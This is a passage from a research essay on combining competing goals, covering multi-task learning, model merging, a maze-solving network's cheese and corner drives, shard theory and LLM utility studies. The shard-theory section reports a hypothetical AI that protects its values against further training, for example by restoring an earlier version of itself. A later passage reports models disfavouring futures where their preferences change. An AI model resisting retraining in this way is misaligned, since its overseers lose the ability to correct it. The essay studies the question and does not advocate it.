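| | Separate networks | Plain sum | PCGrad | Nash-MTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object labelling (higher is better) | 38.3 | 39.3 | 38.1 | 40.1 |
| Distance error | 0.675 | 0.549 | 0.555 | 0.526 |
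| Surface direction error, in degrees | 25.0 | 28.2 | 27.4 | 25.3 |

With the plain sum, sharing a network improved performance on the first two tasks but worsened it on the third. Nash-MTL improved the first two further and nearly eliminated the decline on the third.

On ten simulated robot tasks, such as opening a window, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 90% for separate networks for each task, 72% for PCGrad and 49% for a basic shared network. Nash-MTL took more than five times as long to train as the basic network because it requires a separate gradient for each task. Recalculating the multipliers only once every 100 steps removed nearly all of the extra training time and still gave a success rate of 87%.

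In a third test, the network predicted 11 properties of molecules. On average, Nash-MTL did 62% worse than separate networks, and the plain sum did 178% worse. A simpler method, which adds the logarithms of the tasks' errors, did 78% worse. This method does not correct for conflicts between gradients, but the scale of the errors does not affect it, so much of Nash-MTL's advantage over the plain sum probably came from correcting for differences in scale.

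### Can a tuned weighted sum do as well?

Two studies from 2022 questioned whether methods of this kind were necessary. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as changing the tasks' weights. The compromises that PCGrad and four other special methods reached could all be reached with fixed weights. Calculating separate gradients more than halved the training speed, and using the extra computing power for a larger network instead improved translation into both languages.

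Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that even an equal-weight sum matched the special methods once they added standard techniques against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). Neither study tested Nash-MTL.

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, found that equal weights fell behind on harder problems. On the molecule task, equal weights did 136% worse than separate networks, compared with 54% for the bargaining method Nash-MTL. Fixed weights taken from a Nash-MTL run also did 54% worse, so the weighted sum matched bargaining only after bargaining had found the weights. Another set of fixed weights gave results that varied widely from run to run.

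A search can also find good weights, but it takes many training runs. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, repeated the room test with different settings. Equal weights gave a surface direction error of 27.3 degrees, and the best weights from 20 training runs gave 24.4, close to the 24.1 of a separate network. Good weights tended to make the tasks' gradients similar in size. AutoScale uses this pattern to choose weights during the first fifth of a single run, then keeps them fixed.

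A weighted sum fails in the ten-hour example but can work here, because improvements in a network usually have diminishing returns. As one task improves, further progress on it does more harm to the others, so different weights lead to different compromises. Someone still has to choose weights that give the weaker task a reasonable result, since weights chosen for the best average score could sacrifice that task if the others gained enough.

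How often gradients conflict also varies. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are common in image tasks and small language models but rare in large-scale language-model training, where gradients mostly agree or are nearly unrelated. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports that the gradients for writing a report and for meeting clinical constraints point against each other 53.8% of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence of a serious conflict, since unrelated gradients would also point slightly against each other about half the time.

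### Electing a sign for each parameter

Model merging combines networks after training. Developers often start with one general model and train copies of it for different tasks. Subtracting the original model's parameters from those of a trained copy gives that copy's task vector, which records how training changed each parameter. Combining the task vectors and adding the result to the original model produces one model with some of each copy's skills, without further training.

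A plain average works poorly when specialists change the same parameter in opposite directions. If one raises it by 0.8 and another lowers it by 0.6, the average change is only 0.1, which may suit neither. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. Trim: keep the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
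2. Elect a sign: for each parameter, add up the remaining changes and see whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Merge: average only the changes with the elected sign and drop the others.

The table applies the last two steps to invented changes from three specialists.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Specialist B | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
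| Specialist C | −0.3 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Total | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Plain average | +0.07 | +0.27 | +0.17 |
| TIES-Merging | +0.90 | +0.40 | +0.35 |

For parameter 1, A prevails over two specialists that agree, because its change is larger than theirs combined. The election therefore favours whichever specialist changed the most, and a developer could increase a specialist's influence by scaling up its task vector. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with two specialists, the larger change wins every conflict and the smaller one is discarded.

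Yadav and colleagues merged seven language specialists built on T5-large. The specialists averaged 88.8 on their own tasks, and a single model trained on all seven tasks scored 88.1. Merging the specialists by plain parameter averaging scored 59.6, and TIES-Merging scored 76.9. Scores fell further as they merged more models.

Much of that loss may come from electing the wrong signs. In a separate test with another language model and eleven tasks, TIES-Merging scored 66.4. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a jointly trained model instead of electing them, the score rose to 72.0, slightly above the specialists' average of 71.4. The specialists' skills were therefore largely compatible, but the size of a change poorly predicted which direction would preserve them.

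### What happens to the outvoted skills

An average score can hide the loss of a whole skill. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports results for each task. In one group of eight merged with TIES, four tasks lost less than 6 and one gained 6.6, but the other three lost 14.7, 32.6 and 57.1. In another group, one task lost more than 70 under both TIES and simpler merging rules.

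The study found that conflicts between parameters barely predicted which merges would fail. Similarity in how the specialists represented their inputs internally was a better predictor. If this finding holds, a fairer election would not preserve every outvoted skill, because parameters that don't conflict can still belong to incompatible ways of doing a task.

The proportion of conflicting changes also differs greatly between models. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, about half of the parameters that both specialists changed conflicted. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) found conflicts in only about 12% of the largest shared changes.

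Newer methods are designed to lose less of what each specialist learned. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, describes DARE, which drops many of each specialist's changes and scales up the rest so that fewer conflict. Another method searches for a single set of parameters as close as possible to all the specialists. *SimMerge* (2026) describes a system that chooses a merging rule based on how similar the models are. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applies Nash-MTL's approach to merging experts, treating each expert as a player and its changes as that player's gradient.

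These methods don't always work on large language models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested TIES on Llama 3.2 3B with different scaling factors, which set how much of the merged change to add to the original model. Accuracy fell steadily as the factor rose from 0.1 to 1.9, so the best setting added the least of what the specialists had learned.

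*Task Arithmetic in Trust Region* (2025) gives a direct check for domination. It measures how much specialist A harms performance on B's task by comparing merged models with and without A. A developer could use this measure to limit how much each skill may decline, and keep a specialist as a separate model if no merge stayed within its limit.

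## Trained networks that seem to hold several goals

People who merge several models choose the rule that settles conflicts between them. Many trained networks also seem to pursue more than one goal, but nobody gave them such a rule, so researchers have to work out how they settle conflicts from their behaviour or from the numbers inside them. The clearest example is a small network that finds its way through mazes.

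### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained by reinforcement learning. The network sees a picture of a maze and chooses which way to move. In training, it earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ended the run. The cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Heading for the cheese and heading for the corner therefore earned almost the same reward, and training did not determine which goal the network should follow if the two conflicted.

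Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside that block. Each maze had a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, and in the rest it went to the corner or reached neither. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, but a formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The formula used the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the length of the path from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for the length of the path, so the network seems to respond to how close the cheese looks.

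The pull towards the corner is a minority drive here, but the cheese doesn't dominate it, because the network often goes to the corner when the cheese is far away. This protection is weak, because nothing in these results suggests that the network would ever go to the corner if the cheese were close by in every maze.

### Editing the network

About halfway through its calculation, the network has 128 channels. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, called activations, that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 channels had high values where the cheese was. To check, they replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's location,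 but also something else.

Changing a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the network past the real cheese to a spot the researchers chose. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better still, which suggests that other, still unidentified parts of the network also steer it towards cheese.

The researchers also recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. They called the difference the "cheese vector". They computed a "top-right vector" in a similar way, using a maze and a version whose top-right point was higher up. They then added these vectors to the network's activations or subtracted them.

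| Edit | Effect at decision squares |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No less likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the cheese vector and add the top-right vector | Both effects at once |

In the two failed edits, strengthening the cheese signal did not increase the cheese's influence on the network, and weakening the corner signal did not reduce the corner's influence. A rule that protects the corner drive from the cheese drive could produce this pattern, but so could simpler causes. The cheese signal may already be at full strength whenever cheese is in view, and the top-right vector may capture only part of what draws the network to the corner. One test would be to remove the pull towards the corner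 and see whether strengthening the cheese signal then has an effect. That would require finding the parts of the network that produce the pull, and Mini and colleagues located channels only for the cheese.

It is also unclear whether the corner is a goal or the network just has a habit of moving up and to the right. With no cheese nearby, it tends to set off towards the corner but stop short of it.

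### Shard theory

Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, had already proposed a general theory of such pulls with Quintin Pope. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a researcher, defines "shards" as influences on decisions that reinforcement forms and particular contexts activate. For example, when a joke makes a friend smile, the smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell the joke.

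David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, describes how a shard forms in a baby. By chance, the baby gets a lollipop into its mouth, and the sugar sets off the brain's built-in reward circuits. These strengthen whatever computations were active just before, including one that makes the baby reach for bright red discs, so it is more likely to reach the next time it sees one. If crying brings a lollipop within reach, the brain strengthens the crying and the reaching together, and small reflexes gradually join into a larger shard.

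In shard theory, active shards bid for plans, meaning they push the agent's planning in ways that have worked for them before. The theory doesn't specify how strong each bid is or what aggregation rule the agent uses to combine the bids.

A shard can be as simple as a reflex, so not every shard is a subagent. But Udell thinks large shards can plan ahead and negotiate. He imagines someone who turns down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more selfish. The person's other shards expect life there to keep rewarding the selfish shard, so they block the plan while they "still have a veto". Similarly, a drinker may avoid bars because the sight of alcohol would activate a shard that the others could no longer control.

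A weak shard that can plan has some protection because it can help steer the agent away from situations that would strengthen its rivals. Udell expects planning shards to bypass those that can't plan. Reinforcement also strengthens only active shards, so a shard that the others keep away from its triggers will fall behind, much as an unused expert does in a mixture-of-experts model.

### A handshake between shards

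In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner imagines an AI system that developers train to value diamonds. It also picks up weaker interests in power, reward, games and human approval. Once it understands its training, it realises that more training could weaken its interest in diamonds, so it takes precautions. It might limit how strongly each shard can activate, or restore an earlier version of itself if its values start to shift.

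The shards then agree on a single set of values, which Turner calls a "values handshake". Suppose one shard wants to look at diamonds and another wants to acquire them. The first makes the system stop to look at a nearby diamond, so the system misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more that are farther away. If the system acquired the distant diamonds first and looked at the nearby one afterwards, both shards would do at least as well. Like the members of Wentworth and Lorell's committee or Ngo's coalition, the shards gain by committing to one policy.

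Only shards that are active at the time take part in the handshake. This is a serious gap, because the agreement might leave out a drive that matters only in emergencies, such as the fear of fire.

Turner says that he made up many of the details and isn't confident that events would go this way. Nate Soares replied in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that the outcome depends heavily on how the system resolves its conflicts once it starts to reflect. For example, a person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet decide after thinking it over that the unease was right. If Soares is right, a shard's present strength is a poor guide to whether it will survive, and reflection could help a weak drive or destroy it.

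In the discussion, Turner distinguished opposed aims from competition for resources. Strong shards may remove a weak one that wants the opposite. But a shard that wants staples and one that wants diamonds can trade, for instance by each taking the comets best suited to its product.

Another participant expected the final values to come from the one or two shards most closely tied to the machinery for reflection. The rest would resemble an urge to eat ice cream on sight, which a person plans around and doesn't regard as a value. Udell is more hopeful, arguing that even a weak shard of human values inside an AI system might bargain for a small fraction of the future, which would still be a great deal.

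No experiment has settled this dispute. At the end of 2022, shard theory still lacked a precise definition of a shard and a procedure for finding one in a network. The maze network supports the theory's claim that training can produce several influences that depend on context. It doesn't show that these influences bargain, and solving a maze doesn't require a network to predict how training will change it.

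### One ranking in a language model

Language models can at least answer questions about what they would choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each question in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers:

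probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest had cyclic preferences over fewer than 1% of sampled trios of outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. Linear formulas called probes could predict the utilities from a model's internal activations, with greater accuracy in larger models.

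A model with a single ranking may still have several goals, because by Harsanyi's theorem a weighted sum of many drives also gives one consistent utility function. The results count against some other rules. Nash bargaining can prefer a lottery to each of its outcomes, which a model that averages over outcomes would never do. A veto committee would leave gaps in the ranking, but these would be hard to detect because the models had to answer "A" or "B".

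When outcomes came in quantities, such as a number of lives saved in a particular country, utility often followed a logarithmic curve:

utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b

The constants a and b differ between goods, and the fitted curves implied that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But a logarithmic curve also protects small drives, because maximising a weighted sum of logarithms gives the same division as Nash bargaining with a disagreement point of zero. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test whether models divide resources this way, and in the BioBlue tests, models gave everything to one goal despite diminishing returns.

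Two other results bear on conflict inside a model. GPT-4o's choices between money now and more money later fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, which in Ainslie's account puts a person's successive selves in conflict. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Turner's account roughly predicts this, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the result doesn't show models resisting such changes.

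### Does the ranking hold up?

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubted that a good fit shows coherent values. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. The table gives the percentage of seven-step sequences that passed this test.

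| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped all three models, but the largest model did worse than the mid-sized one. The test is strict, since a sequence fails if the model chooses the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48%. It is lenient in one respect, because a model that always rejects all seven versions passes.

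Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found that coherence does rise with capability. They tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, and made each model carry out the task it chose. The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues counted cycles among existing options across models of very different ability, while Ajayi and colleagues' figures show how three closely related models respond when an option improves. A model could have few cycles and still fail to notice that one option has become slightly better.

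Other studies give reasons for caution about the method. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined whether surveys of models' cultural values measure the model or the survey's design, and found serious limitations in such surveys. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge how much a person would pay for various items. The gap between the prices of two items should equal what the person would pay to swap one for the other, but no single utility function reproduced the answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about a model's own.

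A model's ranking of outcomes may also have no effect on how hard it works for them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was offered preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Text written after a direct appeal for more effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to write better.

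Unlike a ranking, a drive has to influence behavior. This evidence suggests that a model's stated preferences between outcomes don't reveal what drives its work.

### Tendencies that compete

Behaviour gives better evidence of competing tendencies. Wang and colleagues had models choose which of two questions to answer, and scored features of the questions on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. A question that allowed a very helpful answer gained 204 points, and one whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker lost 310. Avoiding unwelcome truths would therefore usually outweigh helpfulness. The two scores add up to −106, so a model would choose a question with both features over an otherwise similar one with neither only about 35% of the time.

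But the statistical method assumes that the scores it fits to the features add up, so it would describe a model as using a weighted sum even if the model used some other rule. To test that assumption, researchers would need to ask questions with many combinations of the two features and check whether the effect of one depends on the other.

One case in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment looks more like a compromise. When winning would fund something harmful, models sometimes refused. Excluding refusals, the texts they wrote beat those written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. An aversion to harm may have partly influenced the models, lowering the quality of the work they still agreed to do. The mention of harm could also have made the writing worse without any such aversion.

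Some researchers look for competing tendencies inside the network by studying personas, the characters a model can take on. Ajayi and colleagues cite studies linking personas to stable internal representations. Researchers can treat such a representation as a direction, a pattern of activations that they can add or subtract, like the cheese vector. Separate directions for a kind persona and a cruel one would be good candidates for the parts in the Waluigi theorem. But finding a direction shows only that a model can become more or less like a certain character, not what happens when two characters favour different answers or whether the weaker one keeps any influence.

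### What a protective rule would look like inside a network

None of these studies found a rule that protects a weak goal. The maze network comes closest to allowing a proper search for one, because researchers can see what it is heading for and redirect it.

In a convincing study, researchers would first find two goals in one network and show that editing the parts behind each goal changes the network's behaviour. They would then strengthen the stronger goal and measure what the weaker one loses. Suppose a network divides ten hours between goals A and B, whose internal signals have strengths 7 and 3, and researchers multiply A's signal by ten. The table gives B's hours under four possible rules.

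| How the network combines the signals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger signal takes everything | 0 | 0 |
| Each goal gets hours in proportion to its signal | 3 | 0.4 |
| The same, but B never gets less than two hours | 3 | 2 |
| Nash bargaining with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | 3 | 3 |

The last two rules give B real protection. But B might also keep its hours because the edit didn't work, as may have happened when Mini and colleagues added the cheese vector. The researchers would therefore need to repeat the edit with B's signal removed. If A then takes more time than before, B's presence had held A back.

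The next step would be to find the part of the network that limits A. Switching it off should let A take B's hours without changing either signal or the network's other abilities. The limit should also appear in conflicts that arise without editing, since a network can behave oddly when editing gives its activations values that never occurred in training.

Finally, the study would have to rule out the possibility that B keeps its influence only because its signal grows each time it loses, as a neglected need's reward did in Dulberg and colleagues' agent. In that case, the network may be using a plain sum. To show that the aggregation rule protects B, researchers would have to hold B's signal constant through a series of losses and find that B still gained influence, or that its share never fell below some minimum.
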